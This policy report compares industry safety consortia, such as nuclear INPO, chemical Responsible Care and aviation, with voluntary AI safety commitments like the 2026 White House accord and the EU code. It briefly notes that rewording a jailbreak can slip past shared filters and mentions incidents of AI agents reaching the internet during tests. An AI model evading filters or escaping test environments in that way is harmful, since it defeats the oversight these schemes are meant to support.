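Companies in other industries have inspected each other and pooled safety information for decades. Six questions are useful for comparing their consortia: what prompted each one, what members had to do, who checked that they did it, what happened to a member that fell short, what changed, and how much of the change the consortium caused. The last question is the hardest to answer because most consortia began when governments and the public were also pressing for improvement.

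### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, and described how INPO's inspections worked in 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. The utility had to reply with a plan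 for fixing each problem. INPO passed useful lessons to other plants without naming the site.

INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

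Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-rated plants less. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

Peer pressure didn't get results at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, until the government stepped in. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more letters, but the owner's response didn't satisfy it. Its concerns led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant down in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

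*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard account of INPO. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one of them could ruin them all. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), Rees considers INPO highly successful but notes that it had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

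Nuclear plants became more reliable. A common measure is the number of scrams, or emergency shutdowns of a reactor. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that scrams put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. Unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes performance as still at record levels at the end of 2024, though scrams had risen for a time in late 2023 and early 2024.

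It is much less clear how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Ownership may also have mattered. About half of the country's reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected some problems in this line of research and found a much smaller effect. The best evidence for INPO's effect probably comes from cases like Peach Bottom, where we can follow what INPO did step by step.

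INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. The budget came to about $950,000 per reactor. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at roughly $10 million, so preventing one scram per reactor every ten years would save enough to cover INPO's budget.

Critics such as Greenpeace complain that INPO operates without public transparency and that it failed to prevent the 2002 near miss at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, where acid ate through the reactor's thick steel lid and left only a thin lining.

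INPO may also be losing some of the conditions that made it work. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One start-up said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC's chair has also defended a plan for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. If the NRC starts to do so, it will weaken the threat that finally made Peach Bottom's owner act.

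### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical makers were already unpopular, and King and Lenox cite industry polls showing that most people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

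Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes didn't specify how much companies had to reduce their pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it hadn't expelled anyone for this.

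Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three dangers for an industry self-regulation programme. Careless companies may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may make less effort once they have the membership badge (moral hazard), and companies may free-ride on the industry's improved reputation.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care had avoided these dangers. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and product.

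The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that didn't. After joining, they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so they don't firmly conclude that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it didn't help. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the programme would have looked very successful without a comparison to non-members.

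Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join a self-regulation program, perhaps for reasons that also affect their pollution. One method uses the characteristics of a company's other plants. If a company joins because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana.

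They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The exact figure is doubtful, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Plausible effects in that draft ranged from a 2 per cent decrease to a 12 per cent increase. Neither version found the reduction the programme had promised.

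The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, covered 2,963 plants and 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched each member plant with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66.

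The large estimate deserves some caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers only 304 accidents, because an accident counted only if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The main model implies that without the programme they would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. That is possible if members run much more dangerous plants, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The matched estimate would mean a reduction of about 29 per cent (0.66 out of 2.25), which is easier to believe and still well worth having.

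Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by what each improvement cost and who benefited. A company that prevents an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and it can often prevent one by making managers more attentive. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and companies gained little from it because the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals. Members seem to have followed the parts of the code that saved them money, while the badge may have protected them from pressure to follow the rest. The difference in statistical methods could also explain some of the contrast.

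As a remedy, members had to get certified by an outside auditor from 2005. King observes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either, though accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a modest one. A likely reason is that the auditors mostly certified management systems, and a company could have an excellent system on paper without changing its equipment.

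### Five looser arrangements

The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team began in 1997. Two crashes the previous year had killed 340 people, and a White House commission had called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The team's members, including airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, study past accidents together, choose the most promising remedies and adopt them voluntarily. The team tracks their progress. An independent organisation holds pooled flight data with the names removed. The team can't punish anyone, but the FAA belongs to it and can turn a remedy into a rule, as it did with equipment that warns pilots of high ground.

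The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other efforts, so the team's share is unknown. Pooled data helps only if somebody acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near an airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in a little over three years.

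Sector information-sharing centres, known as ISACs, are the closest match to an incident exchange. Fear of cyberattacks, rather than a disaster, prompted the 1998 presidential directive that led banks to set one up. Members usually pay a fee, send in reports of attacks and receive other members' reports, often without the sender's name. Generally nobody checks whether a member contributes. There is no good estimate of how many attacks the centres have prevented, because a company that blocks an attack can rarely tell whether it would have succeeded. Free-riding is common in similar schemes. In 2018, only six organisations outside the federal government were sending information to a government-run feed that well over a hundred had joined.

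Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos in 2016, under pressure from governments, and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) the next year to run it. Members add an item's digital fingerprint, and other members can check uploads against it. Each company decides whether to remove a match. GIFCT publishes the number of fingerprints, which doesn't show how much less terrorist material people see. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook added more than 800 visibly different versions of the video, because a slightly edited copy can have a new fingerprint. Exchanges of jailbreaks between AI developers have the same weakness, since rewording a jailbreak may be enough to get it past a filter.

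Twenty carmakers, with more than 99 per cent of the US market, pledged in March 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. They made the pledge to the federal road-safety regulator and a research institute funded by insurers, which published each company's progress every year. In 2017 only four carmakers had made the braking system standard on more than half of their vehicles. All twenty met the target in the year after the deadline.

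Automatic braking prevents roughly half of the rear-end crashes in which the equipped car would have hit the one in front. But it was already spreading before the pledge, and the insurers' institute also rewarded it in its safety ratings, so the pledge accounts for only part of the benefit. The pledge also set a modest standard, with tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour. A federal rule issued in 2024 required cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians at night. Carmakers were given until 2029 to comply, so the pledge delivered a weaker system several years sooner.

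Companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 because they worried that someone might order the parts of a dangerous virus. They agreed to check the sequence and the customer before filling an order. Members mostly police themselves, and a supplier that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including most of the consortium members tested. The industry responded better to a specific warning. When a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, the team worked privately with suppliers and software makers on a patch before publishing the finding in 2025. The patched software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

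| Consortium | Entry | Monitoring | Sanctions | Confidentiality | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US utility with a reactor belongs | Peer inspection every two years | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Grades and reports are private | Scrams down almost 90% from 1980 to 1995; INPO's share unknown |
| Responsible Care | Compulsory for trade association members | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion possible but, by 2000, never used | Self-assessments went to the association | Pollution no better or 15.9% higher; accidents down by 29% to 69% |
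| Aviation safety team | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and agencies | Progress reports and pooled flight data | None of its own, but the FAA can make rules | Flight data has names removed | Fatality risk down 83% from 1998 to 2008, from all causes |
| ISACs | Companies in the sector, usually for a fee | Generally none | Loss of access for misusing reports | Reports are private, often anonymous | No good estimate |
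| GIFCT | Platforms that meet published criteria | Review of applicants | Loss of membership | Database open to members only | Size of database known, effect unknown |
| Braking pledge | Open to carmakers; 20 signed | Yearly public figures for each company | Bad publicity | Almost nothing is secret | All 20 met the target |
| Gene-synthesis consortium | DNA suppliers that accept its protocol | Mostly self-policing | Exclusion at most | Orders and customers are private | 36 of 38 suppliers tested, members and others, shipped disguised fragments |

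### Why the successes may look better than they are

People who want to copy a consortium tend to choose a famous one. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, which they chose because consortia had been key to improving safety in both industries. Studying successful consortia is a sensible way to find ideas, but it can't show which features made them succeed, because failed consortia may have had the same ones. Nuclear examples are especially popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use them, including many about weapons.

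The failures are less well known than the successes, but an assessment should include both. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary programme under which American investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after companies such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities that opposed regulation of coal ash followed a voluntary plan instead, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The carmakers' smog programme allegedly held back the equipment it was supposed to develop.

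Because of regression to the mean, a consortium founded after a disaster can also look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 industries each have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in any year. This year ten of them have one, and each of those ten sets up a consortium that does nothing. Next year, on average, nine of the ten will have no disaster, and their consortia will appear to have worked.

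Meltdowns are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer. The United States has had roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the true risk had always been one in 2,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island was bad luck, the chance of no meltdown since would still be about 10 per cent (*e*^−2.25). The decline in scrams is much stronger evidence of improvement, because scrams were common enough to count every year, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO and how much to the NRC.

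Effort also fades when nothing goes wrong. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, oil companies promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills, but the oil spill commission found that they soon forgot the promise. A consortium's results in its first two years may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will work in its tenth.

### Which conditions recur, and whether AI developers meet them

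Even with these cautions, some conditions are present in the better cases and missing or weak in the others. Because there are only seven cases, the conclusion that these conditions matter is best treated as an informed guess.

**An accident at one company hurts the rest.** That risk made nuclear utilities willing to criticise each other. AI developers are partly in the same position, since the break-ins of 2026 led to bills that would bind the whole industry. But customers can easily tell ChatGPT from Claude and may switch after a disaster, and the European investigations reported in December concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. Shared blame after Bhopal also wasn't enough to make chemical companies criticise each other as the nuclear utilities did.

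**An outside body can force members to act.** INPO could rely on the NRC and the insurer for this, and the aviation team can rely on the FAA. The early Responsible Care programme had no comparable way to enforce its codes. King and Lenox think outsiders are necessary partly because antitrust law limits how far companies can punish each other. Lawfare notes that the Frontier Model Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The EU can now inspect and fine developers, but it has no formal link to the Forum.

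The planned Standards Authority could fill the gap in America if it copied all of its model, FINRA, including the government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that the SEC supervises FINRA. The authority, as now planned, would have no government oversight, so it would resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO unless large customers or insurers required its certificates.

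**Members gain from doing what they promised.** Fewer scrams meant more electricity to sell, and fewer explosions meant lower liability. By this test, shared evaluations should do well, as should incident warnings that help a developer fix its own test environment. Watermarks look more like the pollution code because most of the benefit goes to outsiders, so a watermarking pledge needs checks on actual output. Certifying only that a company has a watermarking policy would repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

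**Outsiders or peers can see whether a member complied.** The braking pledge is encouraging because carmakers compete at least as hard as AI developers. It covered one feature with a fixed deadline, and anyone could check a car's specification for it. Login keys, signed model files and the C2PA label on an image are nearly as easy to check. A promise to share important incidents is harder to check, because only the company knows what it left out.

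The small number of frontier developers would both help and hinder a safety consortium. Seven chief executives are easier to bring together than 26, and each company can see that its own behaviour matters. But if one company stayed out, a large part of the industry would be missing, and it would be hard to find peer inspectors who didn't work for a direct rival.

That matters because AI developers are also more secretive. Nuclear utilities used a few known designs and mostly didn't compete for the same customers, so an engineer visiting from another plant would have found little worth stealing. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn very valuable methods. The oil spill commission reports that a senior regulator had the same worry about offshore drilling, warning that companies might not want inspectors to see proprietary technology.

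A narrower inspection would avoid much of this. Inspectors could examine test environments, access logs and the handling of past incidents without seeing how a developer trains its models. They could come from METR or a government institute, and developers could lend staff only for questions that don't involve secrets. Paying inspectors would be difficult, since INPO keeps its experts by matching industry salaries and AI researchers have extremely high salaries.

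The inspecting body should also be separate from any lobby group. The oil spill commission said the oil industry's safety body should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had long opposed safety rules, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute anyway. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't lobby, so it starts from a better position.

INPO inspects nuclear plants every two years, which would be too infrequent for AI. A plant changes slowly enough for this to be enough, but a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. AI inspections would have to take place before each major training run or release, or at least every few months. To remain nearly free, they would have to be much shorter than INPO's five or six weeks.

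## Securing adoption and measuring it

Rival developers have agreed to safety measures in principle many times but carried them out much less often. A promise rarely changes what a company gains by acting, so an organiser usually has to add something that does.

| Means | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge that starts once enough companies sign | Fear of acting alone | The legal work, and free-riding unless everyone has to sign |
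| Purchasing rule | Lack of profit in acting | Anything the buyer doesn't care about |
| Insurance terms | Neglect of rare, large losses | Harm that never leads to a claim |
| Public list of members | Doubt about who has joined | Members that do nothing |
| Legal minimum | Free-riding and fear of acting alone | Delay, borders and the need for inspectors |

A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough companies have signed. In the earlier example of a measure that works only if enough others join, a developer gained 0.3, paid a direct cost of 0.1 and faced friction of 0.15. It had to be 83 per cent confident in the others. With a conditional pledge it pays the 0.1 only if they join, so it should sign when

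0.2*p* > 0.15

which means when *p* is above 75 per cent. This is only slightly easier, because its lawyers have to read the pledge whether or not it ever takes effect. If the organiser pays for the legal work, the developer has nothing to lose by signing, and any chance of success is enough.

The number of signatures a pledge needs to take effect also matters. In the free-riding example, each of six developers gained 1.95 if all of them adopted the measure, but a developer that stayed out while the other five adopted it gained 2. If five signatures are enough, each developer would prefer to let the other five sign. If the pledge needs all six, a developer that refuses gets nothing, so it has reason to sign, but any one developer can then block the pledge. At the 90 per cent chance of agreement used earlier, requiring five signatures instead of six raises the pledge's chance of success from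 53 to 89 per cent.

Treaties have the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, and thirty years after it opened for signature it still isn't in force. The Paris climate agreement needed ratification by any 55 countries that together produced 55 per cent of the world's emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption. AI developers would do better to use a threshold like the one in the Paris agreement.

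Purchasing rules give a company a reason to act whatever its rivals do. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard for saving power, which gave manufacturers a large customer for a feature few people had asked for. If a government contract earns a developer $20 million a year in profit, that more than covers the $10 million cost of the cheap security controls in the earlier example. But the contract has to cover how the company works as well as the product it delivers, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and a rule about the finished model would not have applied to them.

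Insurers can turn a rare loss into a yearly premium, as the nuclear industry's insurer did. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require a second login step before covering a company. AI developers have growing legal risks to insure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An insurer will care about test environments and login keys because failures there lead to claims. It has little reason to care whether its customer warns a rival, unless it insures the rival too.

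### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
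2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This is the only part of the accord that directly concerns cooperation between rivals. None of the four commitments requires a company to test a competitor's model, warn a competitor or mark its output.

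The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of the practices in place.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support for it. Both had publicly opposed an earlier plan for a standards body with federal oversight. An accord they both supported was unlikely to be demanding, which may be why it went from an idea at a state dinner to six signatures in about a week. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but didn't sign.

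Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

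New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish companies that broke the promises. He added that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation are growing. His second point has some merit, because customers and investors could sue a company that falsely claims in public to have an independent auditor. But that risk also gives companies a reason to make vague claims, such as having "robust internal controls".

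Under the executives' agreement, each company chooses and pays its own evaluator. This is weaker than the shared evaluation Elon Musk described when he said they had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

The follow-up has been better than the text suggested. In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to answer questions about the government's role, and it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

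The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline and still have an auditor who doesn't report until 2029. The task force could fix this by asking for a first audit report by, say, June.

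Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was very suspicious of an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force. His presence doesn't give developers immunity, but they can now ask whether a common incident form would trouble him.

### The safety chapter of the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much more demanding chapter on safety and security. Its ten commitments apply to developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and assesses its models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. It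 also generally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the developer has already shown a similar model to be safe or can't find anyone qualified.

Of the seven frontier developers, all but Meta signed this chapter, and all but Microsoft and Amazon signed the accord.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. Since August 2026 it can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories and has to find its own way to show that it meets them. These binding duties remove most of the advantage of not signing, and they are the main thing the American accord lacks.

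The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet, so nobody knows how strictly it will use them. The investigations it was reportedly preparing in December would be the first test.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on public evidence, using each company's main model at the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

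The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple got 13 per cent. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also made the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71 per cent. That is probably the best available guess at how fully the signatories will keep their new promises, though SpaceXAI, the sixth, has no score and the new promises have deadlines.

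Security of model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. A zero means that a company had published nothing the scorers could credit, so some of these companies may protect their weights well without saying so. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67 per cent without publishing details that would help thieves.

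Content marking had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but companies with no image or audio models got a full score because they had nothing to mark. Among the eight that had such models, the average was 84 per cent. Even that overstates their performance, because the commitment asked each company only for a tool that recognises content from its own systems, so a company could get a perfect score with a mark that no outsider's software can read.

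The scores for information sharing show that companies can join a forum without sharing much. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that passes on information about risks, and only two shared non-public information with the government.

The Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the rest. Membership itself probably earned them only one or two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that companies with large safety teams are more likely to join.

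Newer audits are also discouraging. By late 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the other 12 and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so each could reach three times the median by adopting what its competitors already do.

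Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises that fit what each company does, and regular public evidence. Precise wording would help most, because nobody can audit a promise to "empower" a safety team.

### A checklist for judging provision

Five statistics show fairly well whether developers are really providing these measures. Beacon, a fictional consortium, has twelve members, of which five are frontier developers and the rest are chipmakers, cloud companies and start-ups.

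| What to measure | What Beacon announces | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier developers covered | Twelve members | 5 of 7 |
| Time from discovery to warning | A median of 10 days | 8 of 20 incidents led to a warning |
| Share of warnings acted on | Recipients acknowledged 75% | Recipients checked or fixed something in 12 of 32 cases |
| Shared tests repeated on new models | Every developer took part this year | 6 of 15 new models went through the tests |
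| Marks readable by outsiders | All five developers mark their output | Outside tools read 450 of 1,000 files taken from ordinary websites |

Beacon's announcements are all true. The median of 10 days is correct for the eight warnings its members sent, but it leaves out the twelve incidents they told nobody about. The figure of 32 cases counts each of the eight warnings four times, once for each of the other frontier developers that received it.

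Now suppose an incident is equally likely at any of the seven frontier developers. The chance that a given rival hears about it from Beacon and acts is

(5/7) × (8/20) × (4/6) × (12/32) ≈ 7 per cent

The four terms are the chances that the incident happens at a member, the member sends a warning, the rival is also a member, and the rival acts on the warning. Beacon covers 71 per cent of frontier developers and provides about 7 per cent of the warnings it could.

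If ten more start-ups joined, Beacon would have 22 members, but the 7 per cent figure wouldn't change. It would rise to 15 per cent if the two missing frontier developers joined and behaved like the current members. If nobody joined but the current members sent every warning and acted on every one, it would reach 48 per cent. An organiser with a small staff should therefore usually focus on its existing members, even though recruiting new ones brings better publicity.

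Companies can improve most of these figures without improving safety, so the definitions matter. The delay before a warning should be measured from the first internal alert. OpenAI publicly disclosed its 2026 break-in about eight weeks after a team first noticed agents reaching the internet, but the delay would be only one day if measured from when the company connected the events. Recipients should rate how useful each warning was, or members will send trivial ones to raise their count.

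The checklist is mostly blank for the existing schemes. The Frontier Model Forum covers six of the seven frontier developers but doesn't publish the figures on warnings. It could collect them from its members in a few days and publish pooled totals.

### Should law replace voluntary schemes?

The case for law starts with the companies' record of keeping promises. As far as outsiders could see, they kept about half of those they made in 2023 and did worst on model security, where a failure could hurt the most people. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that liability, regulation and a change in the race itself are the "only way" to reduce the harm. In September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France didn't sign.

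Law is also the only one of the five means that deals directly with free-riding. The EU's marking law, for example, led OpenAI to start marking ChatGPT's text after years of choosing not to.

The usual objection to legislation is that it is slow, and the accord, which took a week, does look fast by comparison. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft that had no rules for general-purpose models, and gained the power to fine developers of such models more than five years later. In America, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" earlier proposals from a House task force.

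But that week covers only the signing. The accord's first deadlines fall three months later, and most of the companies in Wang's study had had over 15 months to carry out their promises. A fair comparison would measure the time from the first proposal to the day companies do what was proposed, and by that measure the voluntary route's lead is smaller than it seems.

Another objection is that rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Privacy law provides decent evidence for this. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that after Europe's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent and mostly dropped small ones, so Google's relative share grew. When a leading developer asks for regulation, as OpenAI did in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a small rival may reasonably wonder whether the leader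 will find it easier to comply. OpenAI says it did so because such choices belong to democratic processes. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's plan would write existing and pending state laws into federal law, so OpenAI would have to meet many of those duties even without a federal law.

But voluntary schemes can favour incumbents just as much, and they can be drawn up in private, whereas a legislature has to publish its bills. Six of the richest companies in the world settled the accord over lunch, and the White House kept its testing framework secret.

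Whether a measure needs a law depends on how much developers gain from it. They benefit from testing each other's models and from protecting their own weights against ordinary thieves, so published figures and some pressure from buyers may be enough. A legal duty is worth the delays it brings for measures that benefit them little, such as sending a warning that helps only a rival or marking text that strangers will read. The law can be short and leave the technical details to a code that experts revise every year, as the EU has tried to do.

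As an even smaller first step, Congress could require each frontier developer to publish the five figures in the checklist once a year, with an auditor's signature. The requirement would go out of date slowly because it doesn't mention any particular technology. It would also cost small developers little, since a company with one model and two incidents would have little to count.
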